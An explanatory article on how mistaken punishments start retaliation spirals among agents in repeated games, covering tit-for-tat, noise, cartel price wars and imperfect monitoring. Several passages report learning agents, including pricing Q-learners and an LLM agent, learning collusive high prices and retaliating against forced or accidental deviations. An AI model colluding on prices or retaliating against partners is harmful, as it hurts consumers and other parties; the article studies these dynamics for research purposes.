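# Misfiring punishment and retaliation spirals among learning agents

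## What does it mean for a punishment to misfire?

A punishment misfires when it hits an agent that did not deliberately defect. The agent's action may have gone wrong, somebody may have misread it, or the punisher's rule may count an acceptable move as cheating. Agents that deal with each other repeatedly can sustain cooperation by punishing defectors, but if a wrongly punished agent punishes back, one mistake can undo that cooperation for a long time. Game theorists have studied this use of punishment for decades, mostly in two-player games. Some software agents now follow punishment rules written by their designers, and others learn to punish in training.

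Suppose two companies each run a software agent, and the agents swap market data every hour. Each agent sends its data if the other sent data the hour before, and otherwise withholds it. For weeks both send. Then a disk fills up at the first company, and agent A sends nothing at noon. At one o'clock B withholds in reply, while A, which received B's data at noon, sends as usual. At two o'clock A withholds because B withheld at one, and B sends because A sent at one. The agents keep taking turns withholding, although neither company wants this and both agents are following their rule. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, call the result of such a slip a "long vendetta".

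### Why agents punish at all

The standard model of this situation is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect, and they score as follows.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A defects** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

The standard labels for the four payoffs are T = 5 (the temptation to defect on a cooperator), R = 3 (the reward for mutual cooperation), P = 1 (the penalty for mutual defection) and S = 0 (the sucker's payoff). In a single round, defecting scores more whatever the other player does: 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two players who reason this way therefore get 1 point each when they could have had 3.

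Repetition changes the players' incentives because each can base its next move on what the other has done. Two common rules of this kind are tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move, as the two data-swapping agents do. Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects forever.

Whether the threat works depends on how much the players care about later rounds. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, measures this. Each round counts γ times as much as the one before. We can also read γ as the chance that another round follows, in which case the game lasts 1/(1−γ) rounds on average. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, computes the thresholds for the payoffs above. Against grim trigger, cooperating forever is worth 3/(1−γ). Defecting earns 5 immediately and 1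 in every later round, which is worth 5 + γ/(1−γ) in total. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when γ is 1/2 or higher.

Tit-for-tat requires more patient players than grim trigger does. The most tempting way to cheat it is to alternate between defecting and cooperating, which earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for a discounted total of 5/(1−γ²). That beats steady cooperation whenever γ is below 2/3. At γ = 0.6, cooperation is worth 7.5 against either rule. Defecting against grim trigger is worth only 6.5, but alternating against tit-for-tat is worth about 7.8, so the same player would cooperate with grim trigger and cheat tit-for-tat. Grim trigger's harsher punishment can therefore deter less patient players, but it also does more damage when it is set off by mistake.

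### Sanctions, misfires and spirals

A sanction, or punishment, is an action that lowers another agent's payoff in response to something the punisher believes that agent did. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only sanction available is defection. This causes much of the trouble, because a punishing defection and a greedy one are the same move. At two o'clock, A's rule does not distinguish B's reply from an unprovoked defection.

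A misfire is a sanction triggered by something other than a deliberate defection. A retaliation spiral is a run of sanctions in which each side's sanction triggers the other's. The sanctions may stay equally severe, as they do between the data-swapping agents, or grow harsher where agents can choose the severity. Only the sanction that starts a spiral needs to be a misfire. B withheld data at one o'clock in response to an accident, and A withheld data at two in response to B's deliberate withholding. From then on, both agents detect defections perfectly, so better detection would not stop the spiral.

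*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) is a survey of such dangers published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation among AI systems. It defines conflict as any outcome between agents with partly shared interests that could be better for one of them without being worse for another. A retaliation spiral fits that definition because both sides would gain by returning to cooperation. The survey also names vengefulness as a disposition developers might try to reduce. It warns of feedback loops between adapting agents and of automated threats being carried out because of a false positive, and it illustrates the second risk with the Soviet "Dead Hand" system for guaranteed nuclear retaliation.

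### Where the mistake comes from

Execution noise makes an agent do something other than it intended. In the usual model, chance flips each player's intended move with a small probability ε, independently of the other's. Mahadew and Shock (2026) apply this model to learning agents with the payoffs above in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*. If ε is 5%, both moves come out as intended in about 90% of rounds (0.95²), so roughly one round in ten contains a slip. Some models make the error one-sided. In *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025), a player who means to cooperate may defect, for example for lack of resources, but a player who means to defect always does. Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar give an everyday example in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, where somebody fails to answer an e-mail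 because the local network is down. They found that such incidents lower cooperation when the partner follows strict tit-for-tat.

Perception noise leaves a player's action unchanged but distorts what the other player sees. In *Strategies that enforce linear payoff relationships under observation errors* (2019), players never observe each other's moves. Each receives a good or bad signal that usually matches the other's move, and neither can see which signal the other received.

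The two kinds of noise can produce the same first sanction but need different remedies, because they leave the players with different beliefs. After an execution error, both players' records show that A defected, but A can also know that it did so by mistake. A can therefore end the dispute by accepting the sanction without retaliating. Boerlijst and colleagues analyse a strategy of this sort, contrite tit-for-tat, and *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* (2020) includes "accept punishment for your own mistake" among the five rules of a strategy for groups.

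After a misperception, the two players have different records of what happened. B has recorded a defection by A, while A has recorded that it cooperated and that B then defected without cause. Each considers itself innocent, so neither accepts the other's punishment as deserved. Boerlijst and colleagues point out that two players of contrite tit-for-tat then fall into the same mutual retaliation as two players of ordinary tit-for-tat.

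The boundary between a failed action and a misperception depends on whether the agent notices its own failure. If a mail server silently drops a reply, the writer believes he answered, and the quarrel that follows unfolds as it would after a misperception, even though nobody misread anything.

A punishment can also misfire without noise. The agent does what it intended and the punisher sees the move correctly, but the punisher's model of cooperation doesn't include that move. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) defines a norm as a set of policies that comply with it, a judging rule that takes the history of play and returns true if a deviation has happened and false otherwise, and punishment policies to follow after a deviation. Noise causes a misfire by giving the judging rule a misleading history, whereas here the rule gets an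 accurate history but counts too few moves as cooperative.

Experiments by Stastny and colleagues include a grid game in which two agents collect coins. Both must step on a "cooperation" coin together to collect it, while a "disagreement" coin goes to one agent alone. Total reward is highest if the pair always takes cooperation coins, but one agent then gains more than the other. A designer who cares about equality will accept that the poorer agent sometimes takes a disagreement coin, while one who cares only about the total will not. When the researchers paired agents trained on different standards, the agents classed some of their partners' moves as defection and punished them, although those moves followed an impartial standard of fairness. The moves reduce the other agent's reward, but they are not attempts to exploit it. Unlike a random mistake, this misclassification recurs every time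 the partner makes the same move.

### Written rules and trained reactions

With an engineered sanction, a designer writes the rule that triggers the punishment. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger are the simplest examples. The coin-collecting agents are a more complex one. Training produces their cooperative and punishing policies, but the designers wrote the test that switches between them. Anyone who can read the rule can ask in advance when it will trigger punishment.

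A learned sanction is a reaction that training produced without anyone specifying it. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) reports one in deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks improve by trial and error. Its two agents trade in a shared market and learn to hold back in ways that profit both. When the experimenters forced one agent to deviate in its first trade, the other responded in every training run with trades that raised the deviator's costs. The punisher lost almost nothing, but it could have earned more by punishing less severely, so its own profit does not explain the severity. Strictly speaking, this sanction was a misfire, since the deviator had not chosen its first trade. Experimenters commonly force a move to draw out a learned punishment, and the punisher receives no sign that the move was forced. The same is true of a language-model agent in *Competition and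 Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), which retaliated immediately against a defection that the environment had injected, then returned to cooperating a round later, after the environment injected a concession.

No one wrote the learned rule, so researchers have to infer it from behaviour. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) compares how an agent moves just after another agent defects with how it moves just after another agent cooperates. It measures the difference as the total variation distance between the two sets of responses, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. To use this measure, researchers must first specify which moves count as defection.

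Some systems mix the two approaches. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (2026), a separate network learns which moves by another agent would harm the punisher's reward. Under an engineered threshold, a move counts as defection if the network gives it more than an even share of probability, which is more than 20% when there are five possible moves. Because the network learns from harm and not from intent, a harmful accident can count as defection as easily as an attack.

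Another weakness of learned sanctions is that training may never have tested them. In Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, an agent keeps a table that estimates the value of each action in each situation, and it updates an estimate only when it takes that action in that situation. If its partners stop defecting early in training, its estimates for responding to a defection stay where its first random experiments left them. The agent will still act on those estimates when an accident puts it in that situation.

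*Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2021) gives a small example of how missing practice affects learning. A Q-learner played against grim trigger. Once the opponent's trigger was set off, play never returned to mutual cooperation, so the learner rarely corrected its estimates for that situation. It settled on grim trigger even at a discount factor of 0.2, where constant defection yields a higher return. When the opponent instead made a wrong move one time in a hundred, play occasionally returned to mutual cooperation, and the learner learned to defect constantly. Estimates about defection also go stale when the learner rarely gets to correct them.

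*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) illustrates what an untested reaction can look like. Its pricing agents were Q-learners that had settled on high prices in a simulated market with two sellers. The experimenters then switched learning off and forced one seller to change its price for a single period. The rival lowered its own price in 1,013 of 1,024 pairs after a price cut, and in 960 of them after a price rise, which takes no customers from the rival.

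### The price of deterrence and faults in the rule

Some misfires are unavoidable. Garrido-Merchán notes that when agents see only a noisy signal of one another's actions, a punishment rule "must sometimes punish an innocent partner". If honest partners and cheats can produce the same bad signal, an agent that always ignores it lets cheats defect unpunished.

Other misfires come from a fault in the rule, whether a designer wrote it or training produced it. Mahadew and Shock describe an agent whose model of the game contains only the moves actually played. It cannot represent the possibility that its partner meant to cooperate but defected by mistake, so it retaliates too much. A misfire is the rule's fault if another rule, using the same observations, would have spared the innocent partner while still making deliberate defection unprofitable. Otherwise, the misfire is an unavoidable result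 of deterring defection given what the agent can observe.

For the two data-swapping agents, the answer changes from one hour to the next. At one o'clock B knew only that no data had arrived at noon, and cheating would have looked the same, so a sanction may have been needed to keep A honest. A's counter-sanction at two o'clock is harder to defend. The disk that failed was its own company's, and A could have accepted one hour without B's data and then carried on without encouraging B to cheat.

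It is harder to judge whether a punishment is too severe. *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* (2021) criticises grim trigger for answering an unintended error the same way as a deliberate deviation, with retaliation that lasts until the game ends. Between patient players, this is usually a fault. But when the discount factor γ is 0.6, the threat of permanent defection deters a player whom tit-for-tat would fail to deter, so whether a long punishment is excessive depends on how much the players value the future.

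## How does one mistake turn into lasting retaliation?

Tit-for-tat has no rule for ending a dispute, so after a single accidental defection, two players who both use it take turns defecting until another accident happens to restore cooperation.

A ten-round match in *Include noise*, from the open-source prisoner's dilemma software library Axelrod, shows how one mistake can turn into lasting retaliation. Both players follow tit-for-tat. C stands for cooperation and D for defection, and the two accidental moves are in bold.

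| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player A | C | C | C | **D** | C | D | C | D | D | D |
| Player B | C | C | C | C | D | C | D | **D** | D | D |

A defects by mistake in round 4, and B retaliates in round 5. They then take turns defecting, as the data-swapping agents did after the disk filled up. In round 8, when only A is due to defect, B defects by mistake. Since both have now defected, they both keep defecting.

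If A had mistakenly cooperated in round 8 instead, both players would have gone back to cooperating. The two slips are equally likely, so the next error during an alternation is as likely to cause mutual defection as to restore cooperation. Mutual defection also lasts until someone errs, and a single mistaken cooperation only brings back the alternation. The players then need another mistaken cooperation to end the dispute.

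Taking turns defecting does fairly little damage. Each player alternately earns 5 and 0, averaging 2.5 a round, compared with 3 for steady cooperation. Most of the damage comes from mutual defection, which earns each player only 1 a round.

B does better to let the slip go in round 5 than to retaliate, provided the discount factor γ is above the same threshold of 2/3. If B lets it go, both players cooperate from then on. If B retaliates, it earns the same 5, 0, 5, 0 as a cheat who alternates against tit-for-tat. Above that threshold, the threat of retaliation deters cheating, but carrying it out against another tit-for-tat player lowers the punisher's payoff. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) likewise describes tit-for-tat as an equilibrium against itself but generally not a subgame perfect one, meaning that after some histories a player would gain by abandoning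 it.

### Why the long-run average is 2.25

When each player makes execution errors at rate e, the moves in one round determine the probabilities of the moves in the next, so the game is a Markov chain with four states. In the table below, CD means that A cooperated and B defected.

| This round | Next: CC | Next: CD | Next: DC | Next: DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CC** | (1−e)² | e(1−e) | e(1−e) | e² |
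| **CD** | e(1−e) | e² | (1−e)² | e(1−e) |
| **DC** | e(1−e) | (1−e)² | e² | e(1−e) |
| **DD** | e² | e(1−e) | e(1−e) | (1−e)² |

In the CD row, A now intends to defect and B intends to cooperate, so the next state is DC if neither slips. If only A slips, the players reach CC, and if only B slips, they reach DD.

Each row and column of the matrix adds up to 1, so if all four states have probability 1/4 in one round, they also have probability 1/4 in the next. When e lies strictly between 0 and 1, every entry is positive, so this is the only stable distribution and the probabilities approach it from any starting point. Each player's long-run average payoff is (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25, the same as if both players chose their moves by tossing coins. Misperceptions at the same rate produce the same matrix, because a tit-for-tat player who misreads a C as a D makes the same move as one who slips.

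The long-run average payoff doesn't depend on the error rate, because rarer slips start fewer disputes but also end fewer. The first slip by either player comes after about 50 rounds on average with e = 0.01 and about 500 with e = 0.001, but the long-run average is 2.25 points per round in both cases. The average loss per slip is about 38 points per player at e = 0.01 and about 375 at e = 0.001.

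Soon after tit-for-tat became famous, game theorists noticed that one error could set off alternating retaliation. The strategy, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, had won Robert Axelrod's 1980 computer tournament, where every move was carried out as intended. Hutter (2023), in *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, traces the observation to a 1981 paper by Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, then found that tit-for-tat's performance "deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low noise levels". In a 1988 survey of the research that followed the tournaments, Axelrod and Douglas Dion acknowledged that the strategy has trouble with errors of execution and perception.

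Tournaments can hide this weakness because most opponents in them are not copies of tit-for-tat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tournament similar to Axelrod's in which each move had a 10% chance of being altered, and tit-for-tat still finished sixth of 21. The weakness is greatest when tit-for-tat plays itself, and Hutter notes that an agent may well meet its own clone, for example when one principal deploys several copies of the same strategy. He therefore asks that a strategy playing its clone lose only an amount proportional to the error rate, so that one error causes a limited number of defections. Tit-for-tat fails this test because its loss of 0.75 a round does not shrink as the error rate falls.

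### Rare errors in short games

The long run can be a long time coming. To see how long, note that two tit-for-tat players are really running two separate chains of copying. A's first move decides B's second, which decides A's third, and so on. B's first move starts the other chain. Each chain begins with cooperation, and every slip in it switches it between C and D. After t rounds, a chain stands at C with probability (1 + x)/2, where x = (1−2e)^t. The two chains are independent, so the expected payoff in round t works out at

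2.25 + x − x²/4.

With no errors, x is 1 and the payoff is 3. With any errors, x shrinks towards 0 and the payoff falls to 2.25, on a time scale of about 1/(2e) rounds.

The next table gives each player's average payoff per round over games of different lengths, for two tit-for-tat players and for two grim-trigger players.

| Rounds played | Tit-for-tat, e = 1% | Tit-for-tat, e = 0.1% | Grim trigger, e = 1% | Grim trigger, e = 0.1% |
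|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.94 | 2.99 | 2.85 | 2.98 |
| 100 | 2.62 | 2.95 | 1.90 | 2.82 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 2.62 | 1.13 | 1.87 |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 2.29 | 1.04 | 1.10 |

If errors are ten times rarer, the same damage takes roughly ten times as many rounds to appear. In a ten-round game at e = 0.01, there is an 82% chance that no agent makes an error, so a developer who ran a handful of such games could easily conclude that the agents cooperate reliably.

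The average payoff depends on which limit is taken first. If the length of the game is fixed and errors become ever rarer, the payoff goes to 3. If the error rate e is fixed and the game becomes ever longer, it goes to 2.25. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) describes the general case for players who remember one round. Without errors, two deterministic strategies settle into a fixed cycle. With errors, an infinitely long game has a unique long-run distribution that does not depend on the opening moves, but in a game of finite expected length those moves still affect the outcome. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) reports that players trapped in a loop escape it after a number of rounds of order 1/e.

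A simulation needs enough rounds for the same reason. Glynatsi (2017), in *Another side of Tit For Tat*, used the Axelrod library to check Molander's claim in 500-round matches at many noise levels. She found that the scores of two tit-for-tat players matched those of a tit-for-tat player facing a random one. At 10% noise, 500 rounds are plenty, since the formula above gives an average of 2.26. At 0.1% noise, 500 rounds would still average about 2.77, and the match would have to be many times longer to approach the coin-tossing score.

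The discount factor γ has the same effect as the length of the game. Hutter computes the discounted average payoff per round as (1−γ) s M (I − γM)⁻¹ u, where M is the transition matrix, s marks the current state, I is the identity matrix and u lists the four payoffs. Starting from mutual cooperation at e = 0.01, two tit-for-tat players get 2.90 when γ is 0.9, which corresponds to games of ten rounds on average, and 2.53 when γ is 0.99. This is a problem for anyone relying on punishment, because the threat of it deters best in long relationships, where an accident also has the most time to do harm.

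Payoffs fall much further with grim trigger. After one slip, the partner defects in every later round, and once the player who slipped sees this, both intend to defect for ever. Each then earns an average of 1 + 3e − e² a round, or about 1.03 at e = 0.01. (Higher noise raises this figure slightly, because the only accidents left are cooperative ones.) The first slip still comes after 50 rounds on average, but unlike with tit-for-tat, a later slip cannot restore cooperation. Hutter calls it "hopeless" to keep up cooperation with such an unforgiving partner under significant noise, whatever the other player does.

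Grim trigger's misfires matter less when players are impatient. At γ = 0.6, grim trigger deters a cheat whom tit-for-tat would not, but the game lasts only 2.5 rounds on average. With 1% noise, about one such game in twenty contains a slip, so grim trigger seldom misfires among the players who need its severity.

Tit-for-tat agents do worse when they move in turn than when they move simultaneously, even at the same error rate. Neill (2001), in *Optimality Under Noise*, studied a version of the game in which players alternate, as people do when they exchange favours, and each move is scored against the one before it. One error between tit-for-tat players then leads straight to a run of mutual defection, because turn-taking leaves one chain of copying where simultaneous play has two. In the long run, the players spend half their time in mutual cooperation and half in mutual defection, so with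 rare errors the average payoff is about (3 + 1)/2 = 2.

### When sanctions can grow

In the games so far, every defection does the same harm, so a spiral can last but not escalate. Many real sanctions vary in severity. A seller can cut its price by a little or a lot, and an agent can delay a reply by a minute or a day. A simple calculation, not based on data, illustrates the difference this makes.

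Suppose each side retaliates with g times the harm it perceives, and always perceives b units more harm than the other side actually did. A side that suffers h units of harm therefore does g(h + b) units in return. With g = 0.8 and b = 1, harm starts at zero, rises to 0.8, 1.44, 1.95 and 2.36 units, and approaches 4. It stays at that level because each side perceives 4 units of harm as 5 and returns 80% of 5, which is 4. In general, harm settles at gb/(1−g) as long as g is below 1.

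Both sides in this example mean to return less harm than they received, yet the conflict never ends because the misperception adds to the harm in every exchange. The level at which harm settles is very sensitive to g, rising from 9 units at g = 0.9 to 19 at g = 0.95. At g = 1, harm rises by b in every exchange without limit, and above 1 the increases themselves grow. With g = 1.2, harm exceeds 31 units after ten exchanges. In practice, it would stop rising once the agents were doing the worst they could to each other.

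Unbiased errors can have a similar effect to a constant bias. Suppose the true harm is zero, but an agent sometimes sees a little too much harm and sometimes too little. It will punish when it overestimates, and its underestimates can't offset that punishment because sanctions can't go below zero. Its average punishment is therefore positive even though its errors average out to zero.

If b is zero and one side does a unit of harm once by mistake, the replies fade when g is below 1 and grow when g is above 1. When g is exactly 1, they continue forever at the same strength, which corresponds to tit-for-tat.

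When the two sides are not equally harsh, the product of their values of g determines whether the dispute settles or escalates. If one side answers with 1.5 times the harm it perceives and the other with half, the product is 0.75. With b = 1, the dispute settles at 9 units of harm from the harsher side and 5 from the milder. If the milder side instead answers with 0.8 times the harm it perceives, the product is 1.2 and harm grows without limit. An agent's over-reaction may therefore do no lasting damage until a less patient partner replaces its current one, so a developer who tests an agent against a single partner learns little about how it will escalate with others.

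André and Day (2007), in *Perfect reciprocity is the only evolutionarily stable strategy*, found the same condition in a model of graded cooperation. Players answer each offer with one of their own, which can be any size. The slope of a player's response rule measures how strongly its offer changes with its partner's. When the product of the two slopes is above 1 or below −1, the point where the rules meet is unstable, and the offers move away from it until they reach the edge of the possible range.

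Biologists call this graded game the continuous prisoner's dilemma. In *The Continuous Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wahl and Nowak (1999) studied how errors affect it. The calculation above follows one dispute between two fixed rules, whereas Wahl and Nowak asked which rules survive when successful strategies spread through a population. The cooperative rules that could resist defectors made high opening offers, always offered more than the partner had offered in the previous round, and offered full cooperation only to a partner who did so too. In the calculation above, the bias b adds a little harm at each step, and always offering a little more than one received counteracts it.

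They also found that cooperation can emerge only if the benefit of cooperating, multiplied by the probability of not making an error, exceeds its cost. If the benefit is 1.1 times the cost, the error rate must be below about 9%; if it is twice the cost, below 50%. Even when this condition was met, more cooperative strategies generally invaded the ones that resisted defectors, then eventually gave way to defectors, so the population either cycled endlessly or kept a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors. The gain calculation cannot show any of this because the players in it never change their rules.

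André and Day left errors out of their main analysis and found that evolution favours a slope of exactly 1, meaning that each player matches its partner's last offer. At that slope, the effect of a single accident never fades. Because a player who simply matches its partner risks reacting strongly to a passing mistake, they expected errors to favour players who move only part of the way towards the partner's last offer. Moving part of the way calms the swings but doesn't restore the earlier level of giving. If one of two equally responsive players once offers a unit too little, their offers meet in the middle, and both go on giving half a unit less than before.

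## Why do even well-designed punishments hit the innocent?

When the evidence is noisy, no rule can both deter cheating and spare every innocent player, though a better rule would prevent the cycle of retaliation that two tit-for-tat players fall into. Economists call this setting imperfect monitoring, and they worked out much of what is known about mistaken punishment in it by studying cartels.

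### Price wars that nobody provoked

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modelled firms that agree to restrict their output to keep the price high. Each firm sees only the market price, not how much the others produce, and the price falls both when a firm overproduces and when demand happens to be weak. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. If the market price drops below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods, then restrict output again.

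A firm that overproduces earns more now but makes a price war more likely. If the trigger price and the length of the war are set suitably, this risk offsets the gain and no firm cheats. Weak demand therefore causes every price war in the model, and the firms know this because each can work out that its rivals had no reason to overproduce.

Green and Porter argue that firms fight price wars because, if they ignored low prices, overproducing would carry no risk and no firm would have an interest in restricting output. Once a war has started, no firm gains by continuing to restrict output, because competing is the best response to rivals who compete. A tit-for-tat player, by contrast, can lose by carrying out its threat. The price war also can't become a retaliation spiral, because all the firms see the same price, they start and stop fighting together, and prices during the war don't prolong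 it.

Green and Porter give an example with weekly prices. In any normal week there is a 2.5% chance that the price falls below the trigger, and a war lasts ten weeks. A war then breaks out about once a year, and the firms spend a fifth of their time in wars that nobody provoked. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for the American rail-freight cartel of the 1880s. Many economists had taken such recurring wars as evidence that a cartel was breaking down, whereas in this model the wars hold it together. (Price wars among learning algorithms need not have the same cause.)

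The argument applies well beyond cartels. *Lecture 8* (Wolitzky, 2024) presents a bound from Wolitzky's work with Sugaya that covers every Nash equilibrium of a repeated game in which any signal can follow any move. (In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own strategy.) A player's average gain from deviating cannot exceed the square root of the product of three quantities: γ/(1−γ), which measures patience; the degree to which the deviation changes the signals; and the variance of the player's payoffs when everybody follows the equilibrium. If two players cooperated in every round and always earned 3, that variance would be zero and they could not deter any profitable deviation, so deterrence under noise requires punishments that sometimes happen even when everybody follows the equilibrium.

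### What the false alarms cost

We can calculate this loss for the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that after each round both players see the same signal, good or bad. The signal is bad with probability p if both cooperated and with a higher probability q if one of them defected, so p is the false alarm rate. After a bad signal, cooperation ends with probability f, and both players earn P = 1 in every later round. Otherwise they keep cooperating. The derivation follows Wolitzky's *Lectures 5–6* (2024) but uses this game's payoffs.

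Let v be a player's discounted average payoff per round while cooperation lasts, scaled so that earning 3 in every round gives v = 3. The current round has weight 1−γ in this average and the future has weight γ, so

v = (1−γ)R + γ[(1 − pf)v + pfP].

A player who defects once gets T instead of R, but cooperation then ends with probability qf instead of pf. Cooperating is at least as good if

v ≥ (1−γ)T + γ[(1 − qf)v + qfP].

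Substituting the first equation into the second condition and rearranging gives

γ(q − p)f(v − P) ≥ (1−γ)(T − R).

The right side is the immediate gain from defecting. The left side is the expected future loss that defecting adds. A smaller f makes innocent players better off, so the best rule uses the smallest f that still deters, which is the one that makes the two sides equal. Putting that value back into the first equation gives

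v = R − p(T − R)/(q − p).

With a false alarm rate p of 0.05 and q = 0.5, v is 3 − 0.05 × 2/0.45, or about 2.78. At γ = 0.9 the required f is 0.28, so each round has about a 1.4% chance that a false alarm ends cooperation, which happens after 72 rounds on average. If p rises to 0.10 and q stays the same, v falls to 2.5.

The formula for v no longer contains the discount factor. The table shows why more patience does not help. It also compares the best rule with one that, like grim trigger, ends cooperation after any bad signal, using p = 0.05 and q = 0.5 for both.

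| Discount factor γ | Best f | Average rounds until a false alarm ends cooperation | Payoff with best f | Payoff with f = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.28 | 72 | 2.78 | 2.38 |
| 0.99 | 0.025 | 792 | 2.78 | 1.34 |
| 0.999 | 0.0025 | 7,992 | 2.78 | 1.04 |

More patient players can punish less often, but each punishment hurts them more because they care more about the cooperation they lose. If γ is the chance that another round follows, a false alarm cuts short one relationship in nine at every γ in the table. The rule still requires some patience because f cannot exceed 1. The minimum γ here is about 0.71, compared with 0.5 for grim trigger when both players see every move correctly.

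The table also separates the two sources of misfires. At γ = 0.9, any rule that deters cheating by punishing both players alike after a bad signal must lose at least 0.22 points a round. Ending cooperation after every bad signal loses another 0.40, which is a fault in the rule. The best punishment need not be permanent. At the same γ, four rounds of mutual defection after each bad signal also deter cheating and leave each player earning 2.73, though three rounds are slightly too few.

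The loss p(T − R)/(q − p) equals (T − R)/(q/p − 1), so it depends on the signal only through the ratio q/p. A stricter standard of proof that cuts false alarms from 5% to 1% does not reduce the loss if it also cuts detection from 50% to 10%. The payoff is still 2.78, and the players now need a γ of at least 0.93. Anyone who sets a punishment threshold for a deep reinforcement learning agent faces the same trade-off. With these payoffs, cooperating brings a gain only if a defection more than doubles the chance of a bad signal, because at a ratio of 2 the loss from false alarms equals the whole gain.

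Players can also reduce the loss by shrinking the temptation T − R. Green and Porter note that a cartel choosing its trigger price and output together would produce somewhat more than a monopoly would in normal times. The firms give up some profit, but they have less to gain by cheating, so rarer or shorter price wars are enough to deter it.

### Waiting for more evidence

The loss of 0.22 assumes that players see each signal immediately and can respond to it before the next round. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) found that reporting accumulated information sooner makes cooperation harder for patient players. Faster reports would help cooperation if monitoring were accurate.

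Delaying the signals can help, as a two-round version shows. Suppose the players learn the signals only after every second round, and cooperation can end only if both signals were bad. Two honest players then face a possible punishment in 0.25% of these pairs of rounds (0.05²). A single defection multiplies the risk by ten, just as before. The punishment still has to offset a gain of 2 points, so the expected loss from false alarms is still about 0.22, but the players now incur it only once every two rounds, which raises the average payoff to about 2.89. But because the punishment is rare, it must be very severe, so γ has to be about 0.98 or more.

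The delay matters as much as the pooling of evidence. If the players learned after the first round that its signal was good, they would know that this pair of rounds could not lead to punishment, so both could safely defect in the second.

*Test-then-Punish* (2026) develops this idea with a sequential statistical test. Players cooperate while the test runs on the signals, and they punish only once it rejects the hypothesis that everybody is complying. If the test controls both false alarms and missed defections, the strategy supports a folk theorem. Such theorems show that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each player more than the minimum the others could force on it. One version uses e-processes, which are running measures of evidence that a player can check at any time without raising the false alarm rate. Another tests the signals in batches.

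Shortening the rounds can also hurt, and how much depends on the type of evidence. Wolitzky compares two cases in which punishments fall on both players alike. When the evidence consists of failures, which become more frequent if somebody shirks, cooperation can survive however short the rounds are, with a loss determined by the ratio of the two failure rates. In the second case, the evidence consists of successes, which become rarer if somebody shirks. A very short round without a success is almost uninformative, since there would probably have been none anyway. Once rounds are short enough, players cannot cooperate at all, however patient they are.

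### Punishments that compensate the other player

The formula applies to punishments that hurt both players alike. Green and Porter assume firms have no alternative, because they could not single out one firm even if they suspected it of cheating. When the signals reveal who probably cheated, a punishment can move payoff from one player to the other without destroying it.

Suppose each player has its own public signal, which is bad 5% of the time after it cooperates and 50% of the time after it defects. A player whose signal is bad must pay the other 4.44 points. Defecting gains 2 points but raises the chance of paying by 45 percentage points, which adds 2 points to the player's average fine, so a fine slightly above 4.44 deters it. An innocent player pays about 0.22 a round in undeserved fines, exactly the loss in the previous calculation. But it also receives 0.22 a round from the other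 player's undeserved fines, so both still average 3. In Wolitzky's version of this scheme, cooperation ends if a player refuses to pay, so sufficiently patient players pay.

Agents that cannot exchange money can compensate each other through their moves. The accused player cooperates for a while as the other defects, which is how contrite tit-for-tat settles an accidental defection. This lowers their combined score, because they earn 5 points in such a round and would earn 6 if both cooperated. Patient players can avoid most of this loss by keeping a running tally of what each owes. What A owes after one false alarm can wait until a false alarm against B cancels it, so the players need to settle only large balances. In the data-swapping example, a shared log showing whose disk had failed would let the companies record that A owes B an hour of data, and neither would have to withhold anything.

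*The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) proves a general result of this kind. Its central condition is that no deviation by one player produces the same distribution of public signals as a deviation by another. The single good-or-bad signal in the formula fails this condition because it is equally likely to be bad whichever player defects. If A had to pay B after every bad signal, A would have more reason to cooperate, but B would profit from bad signals and have more reason to defect. According to a passage from the paper quoted in the reading notes *Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (Econometrica 1994)* (2005), equilibria like Green and Porter's are inefficient only because they are symmetric, and even slightly asymmetric ones restore the folk theorem.

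The theorem applies in the limit as γ approaches 1. At any fixed γ, noise still lowers the payoffs of players who cannot exchange money, and Wolitzky notes that the exact loss is hard to calculate.

### When each agent sees a different signal

In all these schemes, monitoring is public, meaning that every player sees the same signal. Under private monitoring, each player sees only its own signal. For example, a firm might know its own sales but not its rivals' sales or prices. Private monitoring makes deterrence much harder, even when the signals are very accurate.

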